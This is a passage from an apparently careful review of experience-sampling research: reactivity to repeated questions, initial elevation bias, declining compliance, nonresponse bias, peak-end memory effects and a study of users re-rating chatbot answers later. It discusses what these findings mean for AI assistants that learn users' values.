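The two experiments suggest that researchers can choose between three and nine prompts without much effect on average answers. They don't show that three prompts have no effect, because neither experiment had a group that received none. They also don't show what happens when the questions focus on one subject. Eisele and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Conner and Reid in which participants rated only their happiness. Frequent reporting was associated with falling happiness in people prone to depression or worry and rising happiness in others. Eisele and colleagues suggest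 that narrow questionnaires may produce more reactivity than their own broad one. The Polish study's form was fairly narrow, since most of its questions were about values.

### Higher scores the first time

People often report more anxiety, pain or other complaints the first time they answer a questionnaire than the second. This pattern, called initial elevation, is hard to interpret if everyone starts at the same time, because their lives may have improved between the two questionnaires. Shrout, Stadler and colleagues therefore randomly varied when people started in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports* (2018).

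In the first of their four experiments, most participants were law graduates and their partners who answered twice a day for 44 days, from five weeks before the graduates' bar exam until a week after it. Other couples first answered two weeks before the exam, the day before it or a week after it. Among graduates who answered throughout, reported morning anxiety fell by 0.47 standard deviations from day 1 to day 8, although the exam was a week closer. Graduates who first answered a week after the exam, when most were on holiday, reported morning anxiety that day 0.84 standard deviations higher than those who had answered throughout, but there were only 23 graduates in the late group.

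A difference between the answers of newcomers and experienced participants doesn't by itself show which are wrong, since the first answers may be too high or the later ones too low. Shrout and colleagues argue that the first answers were too high, because they were high even when the exam was far off or already over, while later answers rose and fell with the exam as expected. This is persuasive, though nobody had an independent measure of the graduates' anxiety. The effect was larger for unpleasant inner states than for pleasant ones, and larger for inner states than for behaviour such as hours of study.

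Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Self-Reports*, repeated the test in three experiments with 5,285 online participants. In the first experiment, people answering for the first time rated their anxiety 2.36 out of 5 on average. People who had answered the same questions a day earlier averaged 2.02, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. Ratings of general negative mood differed by 0.26 standard deviations and ratings of positive mood by 0.13.

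The second experiment tested whether taking part had calmed people down. This time the early group answered questions about serenity and other feelings on the first day, and both groups saw the anxiety questions for the first time on the second day. If taking part were calming, the early group should have been less anxious, but the groups did not differ meaningfully in anxiety or serenity. The effect therefore seems to depend on having seen the particular questions before, which suggests that people change how they report their feelings, interpret the question or use the scale. Shrout and colleagues had found a small elevation even when students rated their roommates' distress. They also tested whether participants treat a series of surveys as a conversation and leave out what they have already said, but the results did not support this, and the cause is still unknown.

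Other researchers have found little or no initial elevation. Cerino, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect*, analysed seven experience-sampling studies with participants of varied ages. They found combined effects from −0.05 to 0.14 standard deviations and no reliable elevation of negative mood. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* reports none either. By contrast, *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* reports that both the level and the spread of answers differed between the first day and a week later. Anvari and colleagues object that Cerino and colleagues compared people's early answers with their own later ones, so real changes over time could have hidden the effect. The randomised experiments are better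 evidence that initial elevation exists, but the seven studies are a good reason to doubt that it is large in ordinary experience sampling.

Even slightly inflated first answers could mislead an AI assistant that questions a new user and then updates its estimate. With the updating rule that Tomašev and colleagues use and a learning rate of 0.1, the starting estimate still has a weight of 35% after ten updates. If that estimate came from an inflated first answer, about a third of the inflation would remain, and the gradual correction would look like a change in the user. Shrout and colleagues suggest dropping the first observations or letting people practise with the questions before measurement begins. Either would use up only a small share of the answers when the assistant will collect hundreds.

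### Whether a question changes conduct

A question can also affect what people do next. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and Miles, 2016) combined 116 published tests of asking people whether they intended or expected to do something. Asking increased the behaviour by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. For example, if half of the people who weren't asked gave blood, an effect of that size would mean about 60% of those asked did.

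The true effect is probably smaller. A wider set of 94 tests, which included other kinds of question, gave an average of 0.14, or about 56% in the same example, and the more carefully controlled studies found smaller effects. In *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (2020), Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues updated a review of randomised trials after several large preregistered studies had appeared. They still found a small effect, but they could not explain why it varied between trials, and they saw signs that journals had been more likely to publish positive results than negative ones.

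Researchers also don't know why it happens. One proposal is that asking about an attitude brings it to mind, so the attitude guides behaviour more readily. Another is that people feel uncomfortable when they don't do what they said they would. Wood and colleagues found little support for either.

There is less evidence on repeated questions by phone. In December 2020, reviewers searched for studies of whether digital measurement in daily life changes health behaviour. They found 31 and could combine the results of only seven. Health behaviour is also a special case because most people already believe that they should exercise more or drink less, so a question about exercise may work as a reminder. A question about how important it was to "enjoy yourself" during the past 15 minutes involves no commitment and has no obviously correct answer.

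### How little of this concerns values

None of these experiments tested whether repeated questions change people's answers about their values. They dealt with moods, symptoms, emotional awareness, personality and health behaviour. To apply their results to values, we have to guess which of these subjects is most similar to values.

The closest evidence comes from an online experiment with 3,329 people, some of whom had answered the same personality questions two weeks earlier. One scale measured sympathy, with items about feeling for the homeless and people who are worse off, and it overlaps with what Schwartz calls universalism. On that scale, first-time and second-time answers differed by only 0.07 standard deviations, and the differences for the other four personality scales and life satisfaction were no larger. Questions about what a person is generally like thus seem less prone to initial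 elevation than questions about current anxiety, which is encouraging for value questionnaires. But these participants had seen the questions only once before, so the experiment doesn't show how 49 prompts in a week would affect answers.

Frequent questions could change answers about value states more than answers about emotions. Someone rating her anxiety can check her answer against a racing heart, but she has no such signal when rating how important it was to help others while she cooked. She may have to decide what that question means before she can answer it, which would make her answer more likely to depend on what she decided last time. This is a conjecture that an experiment could disprove.

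### Could the change be welcome?

A defender of frequent questions could agree with all this and still argue that some reactivity is desirable. If a user has never thought about what matters to her, her first answers are a poor guide, and an assistant should prefer those she gives after the questions have made her think. One participant in the Belgian study had always considered themselves a pessimist, but noticed that they had almost always rated their happiness above 5 out of 7. The German researchers also suggest that therapists could use repeated mood questions to help people with low emotional clarity.

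The pessimist's discovery is a good case because it rests on many separate answers. It is less clear that questions about values would lead to similar discoveries. People who notice that they have rated achievement highly all week may have found a priority, or they may only have been facing a deadline. The choice of questions also influences what people discover. The Polish researchers left out tradition, so their prompts were unlikely to help anyone see that it mattered to them. If a company writes the questions, it decides which of their values users are asked to consider each day.

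An experiment could help separate clarification from distortion. Researchers would randomly assign people to a month of prompts about values, a month of equally frequent prompts about something neutral such as the weather, or no prompts. All three groups would complete a value questionnaire at the start and the end. The group without prompts would show how much answers change anyway, and the neutral group would show the effect of interruptions alone. A fourth group could complete only the final questionnaire, as in the design by Anvari and colleagues, in case the first questionnaire itself affects later answers.

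These comparisons would show whether the prompts changed people's answers, but not whether they made them more accurate. To test accuracy, researchers could compare the answers with evidence from before the first prompt, which the prompts can't have influenced, such as descriptions by people who know the participants or records of how they spent money and free time. This is safer than testing whether the final answers predict later choices better, because the evidence on intentions shows that a question may lead people to act as they said they would. Their answers would then predict their behavior better, even if they were no more accurate when given.

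| Result in the group with value prompts, compared with the others | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Final answers fit the earlier evidence about each person better, even on newly worded questions | Clarification |
| Most people's answers shift in the same direction, such as towards kindness, but fit no better, and conduct stays the same | Distorted reporting |
| Answers and conduct shift together, away from the earlier evidence | The prompts changed the people |
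| Answers differ on the practised questions but not on newly worded ones | A change in question meaning or scale use |

The third result would be the hardest to judge. A woman who starts visiting her father more often after a month of questions may have been pushed into it, or may have recognised something she had long neglected. Asking her again some months after the questions stopped would help, since a change she still endorses and acts on is harder to dismiss as an effect of the questions.

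Such an experiment would have to be large. Anvari and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,034 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two groups. That is more than 13 times as many people as Eisele and colleagues analysed. A company with millions of users could easily recruit that many, and could ask a random share of them no questions between the first month and the last.

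## Who stops answering over fourteen weeks

Repeated questions can change people's answers and make people less willing to answer at all. The longer a series of prompts runs, the more its results depend on the people who still reply.

An AI assistant might question the same user for years, but few studies run long enough to show who stops answering over even fourteen weeks. *Mapping Methodological Variation in Experience-Sampling Research From Design to Data Analysis* (Peeters, Van Den Noortgate and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 162 recent studies and found a median length of 10 days.

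### Fourteen weekends at a dollar a survey

In *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, Howard and Lamb (2023) followed 196 undergraduates at a Canadian university in a study of drinking. From Thursday to Sunday each week, the students received 13 surveys by text message, or up to 182 over 14 weeks. They had two to four hours to complete each survey, received up to two reminders and earned a dollar per survey in gift cards.

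The students completed 76.5% of the surveys overall, but compliance fell from 88.9% in the first week to 70% in the last. These weekly figures exclude students who had already quit. The share of completed surveys that came in without a reminder also fell, from 83.9% in the first week to 67.4% in the last.

| Share of surveys a student answered overall | Students | Average fall in compliance per week |
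|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | 56 | 0.3 percentage points |
| 75% to 89% | 62 | 0.8 points |
| 50% to 74% | 49 | 1.8 points |
| Less than 50% | 29 | 3.1 points |

The steeper falls lower in the table partly result from grouping students by their totals, because a student whose response rate drops sharply ends up with a low total. The starting rates are more informative. The 49 students who answered between half and three-quarters of their surveys started at about 90%, much like the groups that answered more, and finished at 51%, so a good first week was a poor predictor of who would still be answering in December.

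Howard and Lamb compared the four groups on gender, ethnicity, family background, personality, impulsivity, depression, anxiety, life satisfaction, and use of alcohol and cannabis to see what might explain the difference. They found no significant differences on any of these. Even average conscientiousness differed by only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

This is reassuring, with some reservations. A direct comparison of the 29 least responsive students with the 56 most responsive would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.64 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller one. The students had also passed several rounds of screening before the first prompt. Another 43 people passed the screening but never joined, and they differed from those who did on six of 21 measures, including extraversion and life satisfaction. The intake questionnaire also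 didn't measure values.

Compliance did not rise after students received extra money. Those still enrolled received an unannounced $5 bonus twice during the study. Compliance fell from 84.0% in the week before the first bonus to 81.1% in the week after, and from 76.0% to 75.0% around the second. The bonuses may have slowed the decline, but we can't tell without a comparison group that didn't receive them. Winners of a daily $25 draw also answered fewer surveys in the week after winning than in the week before.

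The task students were given seems to have mattered more. The afternoon survey included a repetitive reaction test, and compliance with it fell by 2.3 points a week, nearly twice as fast as for the other surveys. This is probably because the test was tedious, although late afternoon may also have been an inconvenient time.

### Smokers, a year of prompts and an unpaid app

Older people in a medical trial also answered less over time. Tonkin, Gass and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Declines in Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment*, followed 257 smokers who were trying to quit. For nine weeks, the smokers received one prompt each morning, which they had three hours to answer, and four at random times of day, which they had only 15 minutes to start. They earned a dollar per answer. Compliance with morning prompts began at 86% and fell by about two points a week, while compliance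 with random prompts began at 58% and fell by about one point a week. The lower compliance with random prompts is a drawback for research on value states, since random prompts with short deadlines best capture an ordinary moment.

In this more varied sample, compliance fell faster among younger people and people with full-time jobs. Black participants answered 61% of prompts, compared with 67% for White participants. Howard and Lamb may have found no such differences partly because their students were similar in age and daily routine.

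The 30 participants who dropped out of the smoking trial had been answering fewer and fewer prompts before they left, with compliance falling by 10 points a week for morning prompts and 7 for random ones. After they left, Tonkin and colleagues treated their answers as missing rather than as zeros. This was reasonable, but it makes the reported decline smaller than the decline in answers from the original group.

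Over a year, dropout becomes a larger source of missing answers than skipped prompts. In *Understanding Longitudinal Ecological Momentary Assessment Completion*, Prochnow, Wang and colleagues (2025) questioned young American adults roughly once an hour for four days every two weeks. Participants could earn up to $1,260. Of the 246 people who enrolled, 186 were still taking part after six months and 123 finished the year. Participants answered 77% of their prompts on average. If the finishers were still answering at that rate at the end of the year, the researchers were by then receiving only about 39% of the answers they would have had if all 246 people had answered every prompt.

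*Young people's compliance with the Experience Sampling Method (ESM)* (März, de Vries and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these studies to ordinary app use, and its participants were not paid directly. It analysed a Dutch app that asked people aged 12 to 25 about their mood five times a day for three weeks. The 1,139 users included in the analysis answered an average of 33.8% of prompts. Including the 886 people who were left out because they answered fewer than 5% would lower that average to about 20%.

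März and colleagues found four patterns among the remaining users. One group of 176 people answered steadily, completing 79% of prompts, and another 193 people kept answering about 50%. A third group of 272 started high and declined. The largest group, with 498 people, started low and declined further, averaging 13%. Well-being, depression and anxiety at the start did not predict which pattern a person would follow, and age and education were only weakly and inconsistently linked to it.

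### Why comparisons between studies miss the decline

In *Ecological momentary assessment*, Wrzus and Neubauer (2022) combined results from 477 articles, the largest comparison of compliance across studies. According to a later review, *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research*, they found that payment raised compliance, while other features of a study's design made little or no difference. From the results above, one would expect long studies to have lower compliance than short ones.

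One reason is that few long studies were available to compare. Howard and Lamb point out that only seven of the studies lasted more than 30 days. Another is that each study enters the comparison as a single average. Howard and Lamb's average response rate of 76.5% is within the usual range for studies of a week or two, although their students' response rate fell by almost 19 percentage points during the study. Researchers who plan a long study may also pay participants more, screen them more carefully and send more reminders, which would offset some of the effect of length.

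Dropout can make compliance appear to improve. Suppose 60 people answer 90% of their prompts and 40 people answer 50%, for an average of 74%. If half of the less responsive group leaves, the average among those who remain rises to 80%, even though the researchers receive fewer answers.

Other meta-analyses do find some effect of study length. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (Ottenstein and Werner, 2022) examined 488 studies and found lower compliance in those with more days and more prompts. *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Drexl, Ralisa and colleagues, 2025) combined 285 samples of children and adolescents and found that more participants dropped out of longer studies. About 67% of those invited agreed to take part, and participants answered 72% of prompts, so researchers received a little under half of the answers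 they sought. Compliance was also 0.8 points lower for each later year of publication, so older studies may overstate the compliance researchers can expect now.

The best summary of studies lasting several months covers people with depression or bipolar disorder. *Dropout, Attrition, Adherence, and Compliance in Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (Astill Wright, Roe and colleagues, 2026) combined 77 studies that lasted 6.9 months on average. Participants completed about 64% of assessments, and 28% dropped out. Completion was 77% in studies that paid participants and 65% in those that didn't, but researchers did not assign payment at random. Many of the studies also reported completion poorly or not at all.

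Regular payment seems to raise response rates, even if surprise bonuses do not. Howard and Lamb describe an earlier project, lasting five to nine weeks, in which students who were paid money answered 77% of prompts and students who received only course credit answered 33%.

### Answering with less care

Some people keep replying but stop thinking about the question. Stone reports that response times fell by 32% over a week among 706 American adults, mostly within the first nine prompts. Speed alone is a weak sign of carelessness, because people read questions faster when they have seen them before. But in another study Stone cites, the share of extremely fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts in seven days.

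Evidence is mixed on whether answers get worse as a study goes on. One comparison of momentary reports with objective measurements found that participants answered faster over time, but the quality of their answers changed little. But adolescents' reports of their time on social media became less closely related to the time researchers measured. In interviews after a study lasting many months, participants said they had hurried and given more neutral answers as time went on.

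At the rates seen in a week, careless answers would barely affect an average. Suppose a person's true average for a value is 4.5 on a five-point scale, and every careless answer is a 3. If careless answers rise from 3% to 8% of the total, the recorded average falls only from 4.46 to 4.38. If they reached half of all answers after a year or two, the recorded average would fall to 3.75. A developer could again mistake the more uniform answers for stable views.

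### When silence depends on the answer

Traits are poor predictors of who will stop answering, but circumstances are more useful for predicting when people will miss a prompt. Prochnow and colleagues found that participants were less likely to respond when they were travelling or away from home, or had reported more stress at the previous prompt. By the researchers' estimated odds, someone who answered 77% of prompts at home would answer about 67% in restaurants and shops and 66% at sports facilities. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* similarly warns that stressful events and drinking reduce compliance. *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* found lower compliance at weekends than on weekdays among 626 people in four European countries.

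Value states depend heavily on what a person is doing, so people who answer at their desks but ignore the phone at dinner with friends give a skewed picture of what matters to them.

Suppose the woman who cares for her father rates time with her family 3 on busy days and 5 on free days, and busy and free days are equally common. She answers 40% of prompts on busy days and 90% on free days.

| | Busy days | Free days | Both |
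|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Rating she would give | 3 | 5 | 4.0 on average |
| Answers received | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Average of answers received | 3 | 5 | 4.4 |

Her true average is 4, but the recorded average is (20 × 3 + 45 × 5) / 65, or about 4.4. Ten times as many prompts would bring 200 busy-day answers and 450 free-day answers, with the same average. In general,

error in the average = covariance between the chance of answering and the rating / average chance of answering.

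Here the covariance is 0.25 and the average chance of answering is 0.65, so the error is 0.38.

If her chance of answering had nothing to do with her rating, the covariance in the formula would be zero, and she could ignore most prompts without biasing the average. If she answered 66% of prompts on busy days and 77% on free days, the same gap as between sports facilities and home in the year-long study, the recorded average would be 4.08. So this kind of selective nonresponse may cause only small errors among well-paid volunteers. Unpaid users have less reason to answer at inconvenient moments, so the gap in their response rates could be much wider.

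### Which gaps researchers can repair

If the woman's calendar shows which days were busy, a researcher can average her answers separately for busy days and other days, then give the two averages equal weight. This gives (3 + 5) / 2 = 4, the correct result. Statisticians confusingly call such data "missing at random", meaning that the chance of an answer depends only on things the researcher has recorded. More elaborate methods, such as filling in missing answers from a statistical model, rely on the same condition.

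Weighting by type of day doesn't fully correct the average if whether she answers also depends on something unrecorded. Suppose half of the woman's busy-day ratings would be 2 and half would be 4, and she answers 20% of prompts in the first case and 60% in the second. She still answers 40% of busy-day prompts overall, but those answers now average 3.5. The uncorrected average is 4.5, and weighting lowers it only to 4.25, because the missing busy-day answers would have been lower on average than the ones she gave.

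| Why an answer is missing | Example | What a researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The app crashes at random | Average the remaining answers |
| Something on record | She answers less on days that her calendar shows as busy | Weight or model the answers by type of day |
| The unrecorded answer itself | She ignores the phone when family matters least to her | Test how far different assumptions change the result |

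Phone data can move some cases from the last row to the middle one. Reiter and Schoedel (2023), in *Never miss a beep*, used more than 400 measures from surveys and phone sensors to predict whether 592 people would respond to each questionnaire. Their predictions were successful, and a person's past behaviour in the study was especially informative. A developer could use such predictions to give more weight to answers from situations where people seldom reply. But knowing that a phone was moving or in a restaurant doesn't reveal what mattered to its owner. Howard and Lamb describe a study in which students wore audio recorders. Predictions based on each student's usual response rate identified only 21% of missed reports, and information from the recordings did not improve on that.

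Researchers often check whether earlier answers predict missed prompts. In *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, patients' earlier reports of suicidal thoughts did not predict them, and the researchers concluded that the data were probably missing at random. The check is useful, but it can only use the answers patients gave. If a patient felt steady at noon, felt much worse at three and ignored the phone until the next day, the data would not show the change. Stone notes that no statistical method fully protects against bias when the chance of missing a prompt depends on what the answer would have been.

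### Learning for years from those who still reply

A company that spends years asking users about their values will probably see response rates closer to the Dutch app's than to Howard and Lamb's. Paying a million users a dollar a day would cost $365 million a year.

When people answer without pay, a small group can supply a large share of the data. In the study by März and colleagues, the 176 steady answerers made up 15% of the users analysed but supplied about 36% of the answers. The 498 least responsive users supplied about 17%. Developers who train a shared model on pooled answers would therefore learn disproportionately from the first group. They could instead give each person equal weight, but the estimates for the least responsive users would rest on about 14 answers each, and those for the 886 people the researchers excluded would rest on at most five.

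A personal assistant avoids the problem of some users outweighing others, but changes in one person's response rate can still mislead it. Suppose the woman in the example tires of the questions and starts answering only 10% of prompts on busy days, while still answering 90% on free days. The average of her new answers rises from 4.4 to 4.8. An assistant that updates its estimate from these answers would infer that family had become more important to her, when only her willingness to answer on busy days had changed. If she stops replying altogether, the assistant must rely on an estimate from the last weeks she answered, which may have been her least typical.

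Developers can reduce these errors by recording every unanswered prompt with its time and setting, and by checking whether an apparent change in values coincides with a change in response rates. They could also pay people well to describe, later the same day, what was happening during a random sample of their unanswered prompts. If nearly everyone in the sample replied, developers could see how the moments of unanswered prompts differed from those of answered ones. But people would be replying from memory, so their answers might differ from what they would have said at the time.

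## Judgements at the time and judgements afterwards

A person's answer from memory may differ from the one she would have given at the time. She may have misremembered, or she may have learned something in between. A developer who has both answers must decide which one to train on.

### A holiday rated before, during and after

In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) followed 41 college students through holidays that lasted eight days on average. Most students travelled with friends to a place they had never visited.

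| When | What the students did |
|---|---|
| About two weeks before the trip | Predicted how they would feel |
| Two to four days before | Predicted again and collected a handheld computer |
| During the trip | Rated their current feelings at seven random times a day |
| Two to four days after | Recalled the trip |
| About four weeks after | Recalled it again |
| About five weeks after | Said whether they would take the same trip again |

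The students rated five pleasant emotions and five unpleasant ones from 0 to 6. They also rated three statements about the trip as a whole, such as "I am satisfied with this break", from 1 to 5. For the last question, they imagined knowing what they now knew without having just been away, and answered from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes).

Wirtz and colleagues averaged each student's ratings from the trip and compared them with what the student had predicted and later remembered. Students expected and remembered more pleasant emotion than they had reported at the time, by over 0.6 standard deviations, and also more unpleasant emotion, by over 0.5. The researchers suspect that people forget the dull stretches. Someone looking back on a week in Florida thinks of the beach and the sunburn, but during the trip she would also have answered random prompts while waiting for a bus.

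The researchers then used path analysis, which estimates how strongly two measures are linked when others are held constant. They ran it separately for pleasant emotion, unpleasant emotion and the overall ratings. In all three analyses, only the memory from four weeks after the trip directly predicted whether a student wanted to repeat it.

The experience itself still mattered, because students who enjoyed the trip more also remembered it more fondly. Even so, enjoyment can have almost no direct link to wanting to go again. In an invented example, enjoyment during the trip correlates at 0.7 with memory and at 0.5 with wanting to go again, and memory correlates at 0.7 with wanting to go again. Holding memory constant reduces the correlation between enjoyment and wanting to go again from 0.5 to 0.02.

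Noise in the momentary reports can't easily explain the result, since an average of dozens of ratings is more reliable than a single recollection. But with 41 students, the analysis had an 80% chance of detecting a direct link only if the partial correlation was at least about 0.4, so it could have missed a weaker one. The students also gave their memories and their wish to return only about a week apart, looking back on the whole trip both times, which probably brought the two answers closer together. The study predicted a stated wish rather than an actual choice, since nobody had to book anything.

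### Peaks, endings and duration

The economists' word "utility" covers several of these measures. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) separate decision utility (the weight an outcome has in a person's choices) from experienced utility (how good or bad the outcome feels). They measure experienced utility either moment by moment (instant utility) or by asking the person to judge the experience afterwards (remembered utility). Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is again indifferent between the toasters, so an observer can learn nothing about his pain from his choices.

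People with normal memories make a milder version of this error. According to the peak-end rule,

remembered utility ≈ (most intense moment + final moment) / 2.

The peak-end formula doesn't include duration. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) tested whether duration affects later ratings, using pleasant and horrible film clips that each came in versions of about 45 seconds and about two minutes. Viewers moved a slider to show how they felt during each clip, then rated it as a whole. The peak-end average correlated at about 0.7 with the later ratings, and once the researchers controlled for it, duration had almost no further correlation with those ratings.

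The rule implies that more pain can leave a better memory. In a cold-water experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. For 21 of them, pain fell during the extra 30 seconds, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a 14-point scale. If 8.5 was also the peak, the peak-end average is 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one, even though the long trial includes all the pain of the short one and 30 seconds more. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 17 of these 21 people chose the long one. Only five of the other 11, who had felt little relief as the water warmed, did the same.

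Studies of medical procedures found similar results. Patients in a Toronto hospital rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, which lasted 23 minutes on average but varied widely. Their later verdict correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average and at 0.03 with the length of the procedure. In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier et al. (2003) randomly assigned half of 682 patients to have the instrument left in place, almost still, for about a minute after the examination. These patients ranked the procedure as slightly less unpleasant relative to other bad experiences. They were also somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy over the following years. The odds ratio was 1.41, which corresponds to return rates of roughly 55% against 46%, since about half of all patients returned.

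A later meta-analysis, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end average and later evaluations. Duration had essentially no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well. The two averages are close in most episodes, and differ clearly only in designs like the cold-water trial. The peak-end rule therefore doesn't show that memories of ordinary experience are badly wrong.

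Everyday studies give a mixed picture:

- Across four experience-sampling samples with 1,889 people, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, found that peaks and endings had a disproportionate influence on later judgements of well-being. The influence depended on whether the question was general or more specific.
- In three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97, Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, found no such effect for small pleasures.
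- Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2021), in *Memorable meals*, had 103 people rate everything they ate for eight days. The worst meal predicted how they remembered the week's eating, while the best and last meals did not.

### Answering from general beliefs

The peak-end rule assumes that people can still recall particular moments. Robinson and Clore (2002) argue in *Belief and Feeling* that people use the most specific information available, so when they can't recall such moments, they rely on more general beliefs. According to *Feeling and Thinking about It Are Two Different Things*, they start with the feeling itself, which is available only while it lasts. They then rely on memories of particular moments, then on beliefs about the type of situation, such as "holidays are happy", and finally on beliefs about themselves, such as "I'm a cheerful person".

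The time people take to answer is evidence for the switch. Robinson and Barrett (2009), in *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion*, summarise experiments in which people rated their emotions over periods of different lengths. For periods of up to a few weeks, people took longer to answer about longer periods, as if they were collecting memories and adding them up. Beyond that, answers became slightly faster, and people judged the last few years about as quickly as the last few months. Nobody could review several years of memories that fast, so people were probably consulting a general belief.

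Robinson and Barrett also compared students' quick and slow answers. When students rated how they felt over a long period, their quick answers matched their self-esteem more closely than their slow ones. This pattern did not appear when they rated how they felt at that moment. Stereotypes can influence self-reports in the same way. Men and women differ more in the emotions they report when they describe their feelings in general or from memory than when they report them at the time.

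This may help explain why the students' memories of their holidays, given after four weeks, partly followed their expectations. The study of meals is harder to fit to the theory. Immediately after the eight days, people remembered enjoying their food less than they had reported at the time (75 against 80 out of 100), but four weeks later their average rating had risen to 79. The rise looks like a return to a general belief about enjoying food, but people's ratings before the study of how much they generally enjoyed eating predicted the later memory no better than they predicted the earlier one.

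Momentary reports can also contain general beliefs if people ignore the word "now". Stone, Schneider and Smyth (2022), in *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, describe a small study in which researchers phoned people during the day and asked which period they had in mind when answering. After minimal training, 68% said the moment before the call, compared with 98% after more thorough training. An app that sends questions to untrained users may therefore collect many answers about a typical day.

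Momentary and retrospective reports can be correlated across people even when changes in the two are not clearly correlated. In four trials of digital mental health programmes, *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change* found correlations of 0.28 to 0.47 between average momentary reports of rumination and retrospective questionnaires. Changes in the two measures correlated at only 0.03 to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The change scores were unreliable, which explains part of the gap. Still, if an assistant is meant to notice when a user has changed, its findings could depend on whether it asks about the present moment or the past month.

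### Chatbot answers rated again two days later

Users usually rate a chatbot's answer before they have done anything with it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, UIST 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension that prompts users to rate the answer again later.

BITE works in four steps:

1. A language model checks whether a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini belongs to one of nine practical topics, such as travel, shopping or homework.
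2. If it does, a pop-up asks the user to rate the answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accuracy, relevance, trust, clarity and harmfulness.
3. When the user opens an email on the same topic, the extension compares its words with those of the conversation. It counts the email as related if the words that appear in both make up more than half of all the different words in either.
4. A second pop-up shows the original question and answer and asks whether the user would now rate the conversation differently.

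Someone who asked about cheap destinations might therefore see the second pop-up when a booking confirmation arrives. The email is a sign that the user may have followed the advice, but it doesn't prove that they did or that the advice caused the booking.

Eight people, most of them students, used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Homework accounted for 69% of conversations and travel for 6%.

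| Rating | Times raised | Times lowered | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

On every measure, most changes were for the worse, which for harmfulness means a higher rating. But only the fall in trust had a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and one such result in five tests is weak evidence. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 23%. A standard correction for five tests would lower the threshold to 0.01, and the p-value for trust is well above that.

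The effective sample is also much smaller than 71. If 29 independent ratings all moved in the same direction, the p-value would be far below 0.001, but the p-value for clarity ratings was 0.068. The usual approximation for this test gives 0.068 for just four differences, all in the same direction. Gebreegziabher and colleagues therefore probably compared participants' averages, which was sensible, but it means the finding on trust depends on at most eight people.

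The second question may have produced some of the changes. Asking people whether they would rate something differently now that they have acted suggests they might have reason to. Anyone who had given 5 out of 5 could change their rating only by lowering it. In a fairer test, researchers would ask for a new rating without mentioning change. They would also ask about some conversations at random times, when no related email had arrived. Comparing those ratings with the ones given after a related email would show what the later event contributed.

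The interviews are more informative than the p-values. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Another read several papers after discussing a school project and then raised their ratings for accuracy and relevance. A third said the repeated surveys had made them notice how readily the chatbot agreed, an example of measurement reactivity. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that the survey prompts may have made people more critical than usual.

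### Three reasons for a change of rating

A later rating can differ from an earlier one because of memory error, new information or a different standard of judgement. A developer should treat these causes differently.

The woman who asked how long to roast a chicken chose the shorter of two answers. Suppose she rated it as clear that evening but remembers it a week later as confusing because the whole evening was chaotic. Neither the answer nor her standard has changed, so this is memory error, and the developer should keep the first rating as the better evidence of how clear the answer was. Showing her the answer again would remove most of the error. BITE shows participants the chatbot's answers again, so they can't simply have forgotten what it wrote, though they may have misremembered how they used it.

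Suppose instead that the chicken was still pink in the middle. The later rating is then better evidence, because she couldn't have known at the table that the cooking time was wrong. The developer should correct the training label for that answer but leave the estimate of her values alone, since she wanted safe food all along. One bad result is still weak evidence against an answer, because her oven may run cold and hindsight can make a reasonable answer look careless. Results from many cooks would show whether the advice was at fault.

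In a third case, dinner went well. On Wednesday she only wanted to get dinner on the table, but on Sunday she judges the answer by whether it taught her to tell when a chicken is done. Both ratings are accurate by the standard she used at the time, and facts about the chicken can't determine which rating is right.

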